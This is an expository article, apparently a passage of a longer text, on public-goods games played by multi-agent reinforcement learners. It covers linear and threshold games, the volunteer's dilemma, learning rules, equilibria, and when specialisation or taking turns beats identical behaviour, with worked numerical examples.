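# Public-goods games played by multi-agent reinforcement learners: specialisation, coordination and comparison with human experiments

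## What a public-goods game is and how agents learn to play one

A public good is something that everyone in a group can enjoy whether or not they helped to pay for it, such as street lighting or a clean river. Economists use public-goods games to study the difficulty of funding such goods. In these games, each player can give up something of their own to produce a benefit that the whole group shares. A player who takes the benefit without contributing is free riding, and the rules make this tempting. For decades the players were people in laboratories or the idealised rational players of game theory. More recently, researchers have used computer programs, called agents, that start without a strategy and learn one by trial and error from the rewards they receive. Having several such agents learn at once in the same game is called multi-agent reinforcement learning, or MARL.

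Some researchers use these agents as models of people, while others want the agents themselves to cooperate. Both need to know whether the group provides the good and how it divides the work. A river may stay clean because everyone cleans a little, because one member cleans all day, or because members take turns. The total effort can be the same in each case, but the members fare very differently, and some games reward one arrangement far more than another.

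### The linear game

In the standard laboratory version, the linear public-goods game, each of $n$ players receives an endowment $e$ and decides how much of it, $c_i$, to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor $r$ and splits the result equally among all $n$ players, including those who put nothing in. Player $i$ ends the round with

$$\pi_i = e - c_i + \frac{r}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j .$$

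Arechar, Gächter and Molleman (2017), in *Conducting interactive experiments online*, used typical numbers, with four players, 20 points each and a factor of 1.6. If all four contribute everything, the pool of 80 grows to 128 and each player receives 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20.

| What the players do | Pool after multiplying | Each contributor ends with | Each free rider ends with | Group total |
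|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute 20 | 128 | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three contribute, one free rides | 96 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| One contributes, three free ride | 32 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| Nobody contributes | 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

The lone free rider in the second row earns 44, 12 more than under full cooperation. The lone contributor in the third row earns 8, 12 less than if it had kept its tokens. The gap is 12 whatever the others do, because each token in the pool returns only 1.6/4 = 0.4 tokens to the player who contributed it. A selfish player therefore contributes nothing. But each contributed token returns 1.6 tokens to the group, so the group does best when everyone contributes everything.

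Economists call $r/n$ the marginal per capita return. The game is a dilemma as long as this return is below 1 (giving hurts the giver) and $r$ is above 1 (giving helps the group). In *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*, groups of 100 played with a return of 0.3, so contributing a token produced 30 tokens' worth of benefit for the group, but each player still earned more by keeping it. Simulation papers often drop the endowment and write the payoff as the share of the pool minus the contribution, as *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) does. Subtracting a constant from everyone's payoff doesn't change the incentives, but it does affect one of the learning rules below, which responds to the size of a payoff as well as to differences between payoffs.

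### Games with a threshold

Many public goods are useless until they are complete. In a threshold public-goods game the contributions achieve nothing until they reach a set amount $\theta$, at which point every player receives a fixed reward $R$:

$$\pi_i = e_i - c_i + \begin{cases} R & \text{if total contributions reach } \theta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

*The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) compares this game with the linear one. In its simplest treatment, two equal players start with 24 tokens each, and each receives a reward of 20 if their contributions total at least 24. If both contribute 12, both finish with 32. Neither can gain by changing their contribution alone, since a player who withdrew would lose the reward and be left with 24. The same is true of a 16–8 split, and of any other split that totals exactly 24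 with neither player contributing more than 20. It is also true when nobody contributes, because a player who met the threshold alone would give up 24 tokens to gain 20.

Each of these outcomes is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by deviating alone. A single round of the linear game has only one, in which nobody contributes, which makes it similar to the prisoner's dilemma. The threshold game has many, so the players' main problem is agreeing on one. Wang and colleagues point out that reciprocity also helps less in the threshold game, because a player who gives more may just allow the partner to give less.

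The volunteer's dilemma is a threshold game in which one contributor is enough. For example, two parents wake to a crying baby, and each would get up rather than let it cry but would prefer that the other did. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* describes a version in which the good is worth more to each member than it costs to produce, and a second volunteer adds cost without adding benefit. A group of $n$ then has $n$ efficient equilibria in which no one randomises, each with a different member as the only volunteer. In the three-person game in *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in the Emergence of Conventions* (2022), a volunteer nets 30 points, while members who leave the job to someone else get 80. An asymmetric variant gives one "strong" member a lower cost, so that this member nets 70 by volunteering and is an obvious candidate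 for the job.

In a collective-risk dilemma, meeting the threshold protects the players from a possible loss. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the original experiment, in which six people start with €40 each and pay €0, €2 or €4 into a fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches €120, they keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they lose the remainder with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the treatment. If each player pays an equal share of the target, €20, each keeps €20 for certain. If nobody pays anything, each can expect to keep €4 at the highest risk, €20 at the middle one and €36 at the lowest, so in monetary terms meeting the target is clearly worthwhile only at the highest risk.

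*Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* (Merhej, Melo and colleagues, 2022) reduces the game to one decision for learning agents. Each agent in a group of six contributes either a tenth of its endowment or nothing. The group reaches its target if at least three contribute; otherwise, each agent risks losing 70% of what it has left. Payoffs are measured on a logarithmic scale, so a given loss lowers a poorer agent's payoff more. With these numbers, everyone contributing is better than nobody contributing once the risk passes log 0.9 / log 0.3, or about 9%. For the game to be a dilemma, the target must also require more than one contributor but fewer than all six, since needing all six would leave no room to free ride.

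### Markov games

In the ten-round collective-risk game, a sensible choice in round nine depends on how much the fund already holds. The game therefore has a state, which the players' earlier actions have produced. A Markov game generalises this idea. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition in which each step begins with the world in some state $s$. Each agent $i$ receives an observation $o_i$, which may reveal only part of that state, and picks an action $a_i$. The world then moves to a new state $s'$ with a probability that depends on $s$ and on everyone's actions, and each agent collects its own reward $r_i$. A game with a fixed payoff table is the special case in which the state never changes.

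With this extra machinery, contributing can take a series of actions instead of one. In Clean Up, a grid-world game in which agents must leave an orchard to clean a river so that apples keep growing, an agent contributes by walking to the river, aiming and cleaning, and gives up the apples it could have picked meanwhile. The designer assigns rewards to events such as eating an apple and doesn't have to specify the payoff for each combination of strategies.

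An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. The usual aim is a policy that maximises expected discounted reward,

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Hughes and colleagues use 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. In a public-goods game with a state this matters a good deal, because the cost of contributing comes at once and the benefit comes later.

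### Three learning rules

Suppose an agent in the four-player linear game can contribute either all 20 tokens or none. If the other three contribute, the agent earns 32 by contributing and 44 by keeping its tokens. Three common learning rules use these two payoffs differently.

A Q-learning agent keeps a table with one number, $Q(s,a)$, for every action in every state. The number estimates the total discounted reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Most of the time the agent picks the action with the highest number, but with a small probability $\epsilon$ it picks at random, so that it keeps trying the alternatives. It then observes its reward $r$ and the next state $s'$ and corrects the entry it has just used. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard update:

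$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma M - Q(s,a)\right], \qquad M = \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The term in brackets is the surprise, which is the reward just received plus the best value available in the next state ($M$, discounted by $\gamma$), minus the old estimate. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, $\gamma$ is 0.5, and both actions have a value of 70, which is also the best value in the next state. If the agent contributes, the bracket is 32 + 35 − 70 = −3 and the entry for contributing falls to 69.7. If it keeps its tokens, the bracket is 44 + 35 − 70 = 9 and the entry for keeping rises to 70.9. After a few hundred such rounds, the agent free rides, unless the states it can distinguish link free riding now to lower rewards later.

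What an agent can learn depends heavily on what the researcher counts as a state. In one of the models in *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in the Emergence of Conventions*, an agent's state is its own last two moves, which gives four states and eight table entries. This agent can learn to rest just after volunteering, but it has no direct record of who else volunteered. When there are too many states for a table, as with images from a grid world, a neural network can estimate the values.

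Roth–Erev reinforcement is simpler. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, used models of this family to track how people's behaviour changed with experience in laboratory games. The agent holds a propensity $q$ for each action and chooses each action with a probability proportional to its propensity. After the round it shrinks all propensities by a forgetting rate $\phi$ and adds the payoff $x$ to the action it took. In the form that Merhej and colleagues use,

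$$q(\text{chosen}) \leftarrow (1-\phi)\,q(\text{chosen}) + x, \qquad q(\text{other}) \leftarrow (1-\phi)\,q(\text{other}).$$

Start with both propensities at 100 and a forgetting rate of 0.05. If the agent keeps its tokens and earns 44, the propensities become 139 for keeping and 95 for contributing, and its probability of keeping rises from 50% to 59%. But if it contributes and earns 32, they become 127 for contributing and 95 for keeping, and its probability of contributing rises to 57%. The same experience made the Q-learner less favourable to contributing. A Roth–Erev agent has no estimate to be disappointed against, so any positive payoff strengthens whatever the agent happened to do, and free riding gains ground only because its increments are larger. (This is where dropping the endowment makes a difference: it can turn a small positive payoff into a negative one.)

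There is some evidence that the rule describes how people behave. Erev and Roth (1998), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, found that even a one-parameter version outperformed equilibrium predictions across the experiments of 100 periods or more that they could find. But those games had a unique equilibrium in which players randomise, which is not true of the linear game or the volunteer's dilemma. The rule is also slow. According to the literature review in *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in the Emergence of Conventions*, Roth and Erev's simulated players needed more than 10,000 interactions to settle, and Zschache later found that Q-learning produced stable patterns roughly 100 times faster.

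Policy-gradient methods do without a table of scores from which to choose. The policy is itself a formula with adjustable parameters $\psi$, usually the weights of a neural network, which turns an observation into a probability for each action. The agent acts, adds up the discounted reward $G$ that follows, and compares it with a baseline $b$, its estimate of what it normally earns from that state. It then shifts the parameters so that actions that did better than the baseline become more likely and those that did worse become less likely. In the notation of Amato,

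$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + \alpha\,\gamma^t\,(G - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of the action just taken.

Suppose a single parameter controls the probability of contributing through the logistic curve. The probability starts at 50%, and the baseline for one round is 38, midway between the two payoffs. Keeping earns 6 more than the baseline and contributing earns 6 less, so the update makes contributing less likely whichever action the agent took. With a learning rate of 0.01, the probability of contributing falls to about 49.3% in either case. Real agents make a great many such small updates. In actor-critic methods, the kind that Hughes and colleagues train, a second learned function (the critic) estimates future reward, so the agent can learn without waiting for the end of the game.

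### Learning alongside other learners

The simplest way to train several agents in the same game is to have each apply one of these rules to its own experience. These independent learners treat the other agents as part of the environment. The approach is common partly because any single-agent learning method can be used.

Q-learning converges on the correct values under fairly mild conditions when a single agent learns in a fixed and fully visible world, but when the other agents are learning too, there may be no fixed values to converge on. In the four-player game, contributing earns an agent 32 while the other three contribute and 8 once they have stopped, so an estimate from early in training is out of date by the end. Researchers call this change in the environment non-stationarity. It breaks the Markov assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and the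 agent's own action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the symptoms as instability, oscillation and failure to converge.

How much harm it does depends on the game. In a single round of the linear game, the payoffs drift, but keeping always earns 12 more than contributing. In the volunteer's dilemma, which action is better can change. With the payoffs above, volunteering earns a sure 30, while holding back earns 80 if someone else volunteers and nothing otherwise. Holding back is therefore better whenever the chance of another volunteer exceeds 30/80, or 37.5%. Three agents that have all been holding back can learn to volunteer at about the same time, then all learn to hold back again because only one volunteer is needed.

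Amato describes it as an open question which assumptions would make independent Q-learners converge, and what they would converge to. Policy-gradient learners reach a local optimum under mild assumptions, but that result applies to teams that share one reward, and in most public-goods games each agent has its own. Agents may fail to coordinate even when they have learned correct values, because if several joint plans are equally good, an agent cannot tell from its own table which one the others are following. For example, three agents may all have learned that the group needs one volunteer, but have nothing in their tables that would lead them to choose the same one. A common remedy is to train the agents with a critic that sees the full state and everyone's actions, and after training to have each agent act only on its own observations.

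Parameter sharing is another shortcut, and it can affect how a group divides its work. All agents use one network, trained on everyone's experience. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which each agent's observation includes its index number so that the network can tell the agents apart. Without the index, two agents with the same observations and memory choose each action with the same probability, so their behaviour can differ only by chance. With it, they can in principle learn different jobs, although every update for one agent also changes the weights the others use. If agents that share a network all behave alike, the cause may therefore be the training method rather than the game. Hughes and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each agent its own network, trained only on its own experience.

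### Acting alike, holding roles, taking turns

The members of a group can provide a public good by behaving homogeneously, with everyone following the same policy or dividing their effort in the same way. They can also specialise, with some always producing the good and others always enjoying it. Or they can take turns in the costly role, so that they behave differently at any moment but alike over time.

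In the linear game, the group's total payoff depends only on the size of the pool, while each player's payoff also depends on how much that player contributed. If all four players give 10 of their 20 tokens, the pool holds 40 and each player ends with 26. If two give everything and two give nothing, the pool also holds 40, but the contributors end with 16 each and the free riders with 36. The group's total is 104 in both cases.

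Three rounds of the three-person volunteer's dilemma come out differently:

| Arrangement | Players' totals over three rounds | Group total |
|---|---|---|
| All volunteer every round | 90, 90, 90 | 270 |
| One fixed volunteer | 90, 240, 240 | 570 |
| Members take turns | 190, 190, 190 | 570 |

If all three players contribute when one would be enough, two of the contributions are wasted. Having the same player contribute every time is as efficient as taking turns, so the choice between them depends on fairness and on which is easier to establish. People do both. In *Take one for the team!* (2016), groups with equal costs took turns, while in groups with unequal costs the member with the lowest cost usually volunteered.

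Researchers can easily mistake one arrangement for another if they measure at the wrong scale. In a group of three, a single round looks the same whether one member always does the work or the members take turns, because either way one is working and two are not. Totals over a long game don't distinguish taking turns from each member doing a third of the work every round. To tell the arrangements apart, a researcher needs to know who contributed and when. In a game with a map, it also helps to know where, because members can divide a job into territories and each do the same amount of work in a different place.

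Agents with identical policies can still act differently in the same round. For example, if all three players follow the rule "volunteer if everyone else has volunteered more recently than you", they rotate perfectly once something has settled who goes first. This rule requires agents to observe or remember who did what. An agent whose state contains only its own last two moves can still come to volunteer every third round, but its rewards are its only evidence of whether its turns fit with the others'.

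## Game theory: when identical players need to act differently

In the linear game, a group does best when all its members act alike and contribute everything, because each contributed token adds the same amount to the group's total. If two players in the four-player example contribute fully and two free ride, they have clearly divided the labour, but this specialisation is a partial failure to cooperate because the group ends up with 104 tokens instead of the 128 it would have if all four contributed fully.

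In the linear game, randomness alone does not lower the average total, which depends only on the average contribution. If all four players toss a coin each round to decide whether to contribute everything or nothing, the pool varies from round to round, but the average total is again 104. With a threshold, the variation itself does harm, because contributions are wasted when too few players contribute, as are the extra contributions when too many do.

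### Three contributors out of six

In *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (1984), Palfrey and Rosenthal analysed games in which each player contributes a fixed amount or nothing, and the group gets the good if enough players contribute. For example, a group of six might need three contributors, as in the collective-risk game that Merhej and colleagues gave their learning agents. Suppose the good is worth 1 to each player and a contribution costs 0.2, which a contributor loses even if the group falls short.

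Suppose that the players can't communicate and all follow the same policy. If the policy is to contribute, six players pay when three would do. If it is not to contribute, the group gets nothing. The remaining option is for each player to contribute with some probability $p$, independently of the others. The group then succeeds with probability

$$P(p) = \sum_{k=3}^{6} \binom{6}{k} p^k (1-p)^{6-k}.$$

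If $p$ is one half, an average of three of the six players contribute, which is the number needed, but the actual number often differs. Of the 64 equally likely outcomes, 22 have fewer than three contributors, 20 have exactly three and 22 have more, so the group succeeds about 66% of the time. For the group to succeed about 95% of the time, each player must contribute with a probability near 0.73. That means 4.4 contributors on average, whereas a group with fixed roles would succeed every time with only three.

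| What the players do | Chance of success | Average number of contributors | Group's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Each contributes with probability 0.50 | 66% | 3.0 | 3.34 |
| Each contributes with probability 0.73 | 95% | 4.4 | 4.83 |
| Each contributes with probability 0.83 | 99% | 5.0 | 4.95 |
| All six contribute | 100% | 6 | 4.80 |
| Three fixed players contribute | 100% | 3 | 5.40 |

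At this cost, identical players do best when each contributes with probability 0.83. This earns the group 4.95, barely more than if everyone contributed, while fixed roles earn it 5.40. The difference of 0.45 is the game's heterogeneity gain, which is the best group reward when players may differ minus the best when all must act alike. The gain here can't exceed 0.6, the cost of three unnecessary contributions, because identical players can always all contribute. The gain is therefore small when the cost of contributing is very low.

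The six players are equally able and have the same goal, so the benefit of specialising comes entirely from the threshold.

### Choosing the three

Once exactly three players are contributing, nobody has a reason to change. A contributor who withdrew would save 0.2 but lose the good, which is worth 1. A free rider who contributed would give up 0.2 for something the group already has. Palfrey and Rosenthal showed that the efficient number of contributors is always an equilibrium in such games. But when the group needs more than one contributor, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody contributes, since a lone contributor would give up 0.2 without producing the good.

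Dufwenberg and Patel (2014), in *Reciprocity Networks and the Participation Problem*, separate two problems with the example of a boss who emails the staff asking for exactly two union representatives. Everyone wants the posts filled, but the staff might fail to fill them, which is a problem of efficiency. Even if they avoid that, they still have to settle who the two will be, which is a problem of coordination. Refunding contributions when a group falls short helps with the first problem, because it removes the risk of contributing for nothing, but it doesn't help the group choose who will contribute.

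In the six-player game there are 20 ways to pick the three contributors, all equally good for the group. But a contributor ends with 0.8 and a free rider with 1.0, so each player prefers the ten assignments in which they free ride. The payoffs don't favour any particular assignment, and whichever one the group settles on is unequal unless the players take turns contributing.

For this reason, some theorists set these equilibria aside. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, assume that identical players cannot identify roles, and study only equilibria in which everyone uses the same probability. They acknowledge that the assumption fails when group members meet repeatedly and can respond to what happened before. Learning agents usually meet repeatedly, so what they can observe and remember affects which equilibria they can reach.

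A shared probability is an equilibrium only if each player is indifferent between contributing and holding back. A contribution makes a difference only when exactly two of the other five players contribute. The chance of that, multiplied by the good's value of 1, must equal the cost $c$:

$$10\,p^2(1-p)^3 = c.$$

With a cost of 0.2, this equation has two solutions, at about 0.20 and 0.63. At the higher one, the group succeeds 86% of the time and its expected total payoff is 4.41. The players contribute with a lower probability than the 0.83 that would be best for them all, because each one weighs the cost against its own benefit and ignores the benefit to the other five. The left-hand side never exceeds about 0.35, so if a contribution costs more than that, the only equilibrium in which all players act alike is for nobody to contribute. Having three fixed players contribute while the other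 three do not is still an equilibrium at any cost below 1.

The lower solution, 0.20, is a tipping point. Chen, Gross and Dieckmann (2013), in *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas*, modelled a large population in which groups form at random and the more successful strategy spreads over time. In a population like this, the share of contributors moves towards 63% if it starts above 20%, and towards zero if it starts below, because a contribution is nearly always wasted when contributors are rare. Chen and colleagues call the second outcome a defection trap. Their players keep meeting new partners, so they cannot develop roles within a group, but the calculation shows why the starting point can decide whether learners ever provide the good.

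Without roles, larger groups also do worse. Nöldeke and Peña proved that when the group grows and the threshold stays the same, the best shared-probability equilibrium gives a lower chance of success and a lower payoff to each member. With a threshold of three and a cost of 0.2, the chance of success falls from 86% in a group of six towards about 64% in very large groups. With a threshold of six and the same cost, groups of more than 22 can't sustain any contributions this way. Groups with fixed roles avoid this problem because the same three or six people keep providing the good as more members join and benefit from it.

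### Dividing the contribution instead

Players don't need roles if they can contribute any amount. Suppose the six-player group needs three full contributions in total, but a player may make half of one. If everyone gives half, each gives up 0.1 and ends with 0.9, and the group's total is 5.40, the same as with three specialists. This is an equilibrium, like the equal split in Wang and colleagues' two-player threshold game. It treats the players equally and is easier to find than one role assignment among 20.

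So a threshold makes different roles necessary only when contributions are all-or-nothing. Whether they are depends on the task in real life, and on the actions the designer gives the agents in a simulation.

Sharing the cost among the volunteers is less effective. *On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing* (2026) considers a game in which one volunteer is enough and several volunteers split a fixed cost equally, so any number of volunteers above zero is efficient. If the players meet only once and don't randomise, every equilibrium has a single volunteer, because a second would bear half the cost of something it would get anyway. If they meet indefinitely and care enough about the future, they can sustain any number of volunteers by threatening to stop cooperating for good if anyone drops out.

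### One volunteer is enough

The volunteer's dilemma is the threshold game in its simplest form. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, introduced it as a model of situations in which everyone waits for someone else to act. Let the good be worth $U$ to each of $N$ players, let volunteering cost $K$, which is less than $U$, and suppose that each player holds back with the same probability $q$. A volunteer gets $U-K$ for certain. A player who holds back gets $U$ unless the other $N-1$ players all hold back too, which happens with probability $q^{N-1}$. In equilibrium the two options must be equally good:

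$$U - K = U\left(1 - q^{N-1}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \left(\frac{K}{U}\right)^{1/(N-1)}.$$

The group fails when all $N$ players hold back, which has probability $q^N$, or $(K/U)^{N/(N-1)}$. If the good is worth 100 and volunteering costs 50, the results are as follows.

| Number of players | Each holds back with probability | Nobody volunteers | Group's expected total | Total with one fixed volunteer |
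|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 100 | 150 |
| 3 | 71% | 35% | 150 | 250 |
| 5 | 84% | 42% | 250 | 450 |
| 10 | 93% | 46% | 500 | 950 |

A larger group is more likely to fail, even though it has more potential volunteers. Whatever the group's size, a player is indifferent about volunteering only if there is a 50% chance that all the others will hold back. The group fails if that player holds back too, which becomes more likely as the group grows. Each player's expected payoff is 50 in every case, the same as it would get by volunteering.

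Diekmann considered a possible solution called superrationality. On this view, identical players who reason identically will reach the same answer, so each should choose the probability of volunteering that would be best if everyone used it. In a group of five, that probability is about 44%. The group then fails less than 6% of the time, and each player's expected payoff is about 72. This isn't an equilibrium, because if the other four behave this way, there is only a 10% chance that none of them volunteers, so a selfish player does better by never volunteering.

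The $N$ asymmetric equilibria each have a single volunteer, so they never fail, and a group of five earns 450 instead of 250. They are also easier to sustain than superrationality, because the volunteer knows that nobody else will act and prefers 50 to nothing, and the others have what they want. As in the six-player game, the difficulty is selecting one. Selection is hardest when the players are identical, meet once and can't talk, and the mixed equilibrium is then a reasonable guess at what they will do.

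People volunteer somewhat more often than the theory predicts. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, gave students this game once, on paper, with the same ratio of cost to benefit. In the two-player version 39% held back, compared with a predicted 50%, and in the five-player version 72% did, compared with 84%. If players choosing at those rates met at random, pairs would fail about 15% of the time and groups of five about 19%. The larger groups would fail more often, as the theory predicts, but both failure rates are much lower than predicted.

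The mixed equilibrium predicts behaviour far less accurately when the players' costs differ. One of Diekmann's treatments paired a strong player, whose cost of volunteering was 20, with a weak player, whose cost was 80. In the mixed equilibrium, each player's probability of volunteering has to keep the *other* player indifferent, so it oddly predicts that the strong player won't volunteer 80% of the time and the weak one only 20%. Among the students, 16% of those in the strong position and 93% of those in the weak position didn't volunteer. Their behaviour was much closer to Thomas Schelling's theory of focal points, in which people who can't communicate look for a solution that stands out. Here, that solution was for the player with the lower cost to volunteer. The results for groups of five were less clear.

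A difference in cost can thus solve the selection problem, though not necessarily at the lowest cost to the group. In *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*, Myatt and Wallace studied players who keep revising their choices, usually but not always to the better reply. They found that this process can favour a volunteer with a higher cost in the long run if that volunteer's behaviour is more stable. The outcome can therefore depend on how players learn as well as on their payoffs.

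### When taking turns pays

Rotation would remove the unfairness of a fixed volunteer without any loss to the group. In a repeated volunteer's dilemma, it is also quite robust once it has begun. The player whose turn it is expects the others to hold back, so it is in that player's own interest to volunteer, even without a threat.

However, a rotation isn't always worthwhile, and it isn't always so stable. In *How Individuals Learn to Take Turns*, Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues (2005) worked out when taking turns is worthwhile in two-player games, using a route-choice game as their main example. Two drivers choose each day between a freeway and a side road. If both take the freeway, each gets 0 points. If they split up, the one on the freeway gets 300 and the one on the side road gets −100. If both take the side road, each gets −200. The conflict is similar to the one in a public-goods game.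 Taking the side road is a sacrifice that benefits the other driver, but it benefits no one if both do it at once.

Let $P_{11}$ be what each player gets when both choose the better of the two matching options, and let $P_{12}$ and $P_{21}$ be the two payoffs when they choose differently. Alternating gives each player the average of the last two, so it beats matching when

$$P_{12} + P_{21} > 2P_{11}.$$

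The road game meets the condition because 300 − 100 is greater than 0, and drivers who alternate average 100 points a day each. Helbing and colleagues also applied the condition to two versions of the prisoner's dilemma that differ only in the reward for defecting against a cooperator. The last two rows of the table show the condition applied to two-player versions of the linear game and the volunteer's dilemma.

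| Game | Each player's payoff when both make the better matching choice | Payoffs when they differ | Average from alternating | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route choice | 0 | 300 and −100 | 100 | Alternating |
| Prisoner's dilemma, lone defector gets 100 | 0 | 100 and −300 | −100 | Both cooperate |
| Prisoner's dilemma, lone defector gets 500 | 0 | 500 and −300 | 100 | Alternating |
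| Linear game, 20 tokens each, factor 1.6 | 32 | 36 and 16 | 26 | Both contribute |
| Volunteer's dilemma, benefit 100, cost 50 | 50 | 100 and 50 | 75 | Alternating |

The linear game fails the condition whenever the factor is above 1, because every token a player keeps while "resting" lowers the group's total payoff. The volunteer's dilemma always meets it, because a second volunteer lowers their own payoff without benefiting anyone.

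The route game and the volunteer's dilemma both favour alternation, but it is less stable in the route game because a driver does better on the freeway whatever the other driver does. A driver who always took the side road would lose 100 points a day and would do better to switch to the freeway, so fixed roles won't last among selfish drivers. Drivers also have an incentive to stop alternating. Over two days, each collects 200 points if both alternate, but one who stays on the freeway while the other keeps alternating collects 300. The other driver can retaliate by staying on the freeway too, which returns both to 0 until someone risks another day on the side road.

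Helbing and colleagues first modelled this with standard equations from evolutionary game theory, but this led to both drivers taking the freeway. They then built a simple learner that follows a "win-stay, lose-shift" rule. The agent notes which road it just took and how many drivers were on the freeway, and it has one current response to each such situation, either to stay or to switch. When a situation recurs, the agent reverses its response if its average payoff since the last occurrence is lower than its average over the past two rounds. It also reverses responses at random, more often when its recent payoffs are poor. With the settings Helbing and colleagues used, the chance of a random reversal is about 8% per round when the average payoff is 0, and it falls to zero when the average reaches 100.

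Both agents start on the freeway, and their habit is to stay there and to return at once if they leave. At some point a random reversal sends one of them to the side road, where it earns −100 while the other earns 300. Normally it then goes back and nothing has changed. But if the second agent has also, by chance, reversed its response to having the freeway to itself, it moves to the side road just as the first returns. If the first agent then makes the same change, they keep swapping. Both now average exactly 100 over any two rounds, so the random reversals stop. Each agent has learned one new habit, leaving the freeway after having it alone.

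The agents do this without any concern for fairness or any model of the other driver. In the two prisoner's dilemmas, the same learners came to cooperate simultaneously in the version where that gives a higher payoff and to alternate in the other. The design gives them some help, though. The rule that switches off exploration uses the best achievable average, which the researchers supplied, and the two-round memory happens to match a two-round cycle. Cooperation could break down from time to time when the memory covered an odd number of rounds, and it never appeared without random reversals.

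Learning to alternate also takes time, because the drivers must first swap roads by chance. If each driver changes roads with frequency $r$, the expected wait for two drivers to swap is $2/r^2$ rounds, or 50 rounds if each changes in a fifth of rounds. With four drivers, two must move each way in the same round, and Helbing and colleagues' formula gives about 1,670 rounds at the same rate of change. This is a minimum, since the first successful swap may not last. Among people who played the two-driver game for 300 rounds, 17 of 24 pairs settled into lasting alternation, while groups of four without previous experience rarely did.

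## Simulations with a shared reward: when specialists beat generalists

In the volunteer's dilemma, having the same player volunteer every time is efficient for the group, but that player earns less than the others. Researchers can study efficiency separately from this inequality by rewarding every agent with the whole group's score. An agent that only cleans the river then earns as much as one that only eats apples, and neither can gain by leaving the work to the other. The remaining question is whether the group earns more when its members specialise.

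Agents that share a reward have no incentive to free-ride, so these simulations show which arrangements are efficient, not what selfish learners will do. Suppose one agent cleans while another picks ten apples. If they share the reward, both learn from a score of ten. But if each earns only what it picks, the cleaner gets nothing and has no incentive to keep cleaning, even if that would be efficient. Agents with individual rewards can also differ in their social preferences, as in some of the Clean Up simulations, whereas here all the agents maximise the same reward.

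### Dividing effort among tasks

Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, worked out when differences pay for a team of $N$ agents that divides its effort among $M$ tasks. Agent $i$ puts effort $r_{ij}$ into task $j$, and its efforts can't add up to more than 1. Together the efforts form a matrix $A$ with a row for each agent and a column for each task. An inner aggregator $T_j$ turns column $a_j$, everyone's effort on task $j$, into a score for that task. An outer aggregator $U$ then combines the scores into the team's reward:

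$$R(A) = U\big(T_1(a_1), \dots, T_M(a_M)\big).$$

The inner aggregator combines the agents' efforts within each task. If it is the sum or the mean, efforts add up, as in the linear public-goods game. If it is the maximum, only the largest effort counts, as when one agent is enough to find a lost object. If it is the minimum, only the smallest effort counts. The outer aggregator combines the results of the tasks into the team's reward. If it is the minimum, the reward depends on the task the team does worst, and if it is the maximum, the team needs to do well at only one task. Both aggregators treat agents and tasks as interchangeable, and extra effort never lowers the reward.

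Agents act alike if every row of the matrix is the same. The heterogeneity gain is then

$$\Delta R = R_{\text{het}} - R_{\text{hom}},$$

the best reward when rows may differ minus the best when they must match. In the game that needed three contributors out of six, identical players could also toss coins. Amir and colleagues compare fixed allocations instead.

Take two agents and two tasks, and suppose that one agent is enough for each task but the team needs both done. The inner aggregator is the maximum and the outer one is the minimum. If both agents put effort $c$ into the first task and $1-c$ into the second, the scores are $c$ and $1-c$, and the lower of the two is highest at an even split. The best identical team and the best specialised team are therefore

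$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 0.5\end{pmatrix} \text{ with } R = 0.5, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} \text{ with } R = 1.$$

The heterogeneity gain is 0.5. With $M$ tasks and at least as many agents, the gain is $(M-1)/M$, because identical agents can give each task only $1/M$ of their effort, while specialists can give every task the full effort of at least one agent.

Specialists lose their advantage if efforts add up. With the mean as the inner aggregator, each task scores 0.5 in both matrices, because two half-efforts count as much as one whole effort. A group in which everyone splits their effort equally between cleaning the river and picking apples then does as well as a group of specialists.

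The answer changes again if an agent has to choose one task and can't split its effort. Two identical agents both pick the same task, the other task gets nothing, and the team's reward is 0. Specialists earn 0.5 if the inner aggregator is the mean and 1 if it is the maximum, and all of that is heterogeneity gain. (Identical agents that tossed a coin would cover both tasks half the time, which would halve the gain in each case.)

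### Why curvature matters

Both matrices above put one unit of effort into each task. They differ in whether that unit comes from one agent or from two, so the gain depends on how a task's score changes when the same effort is more concentrated.

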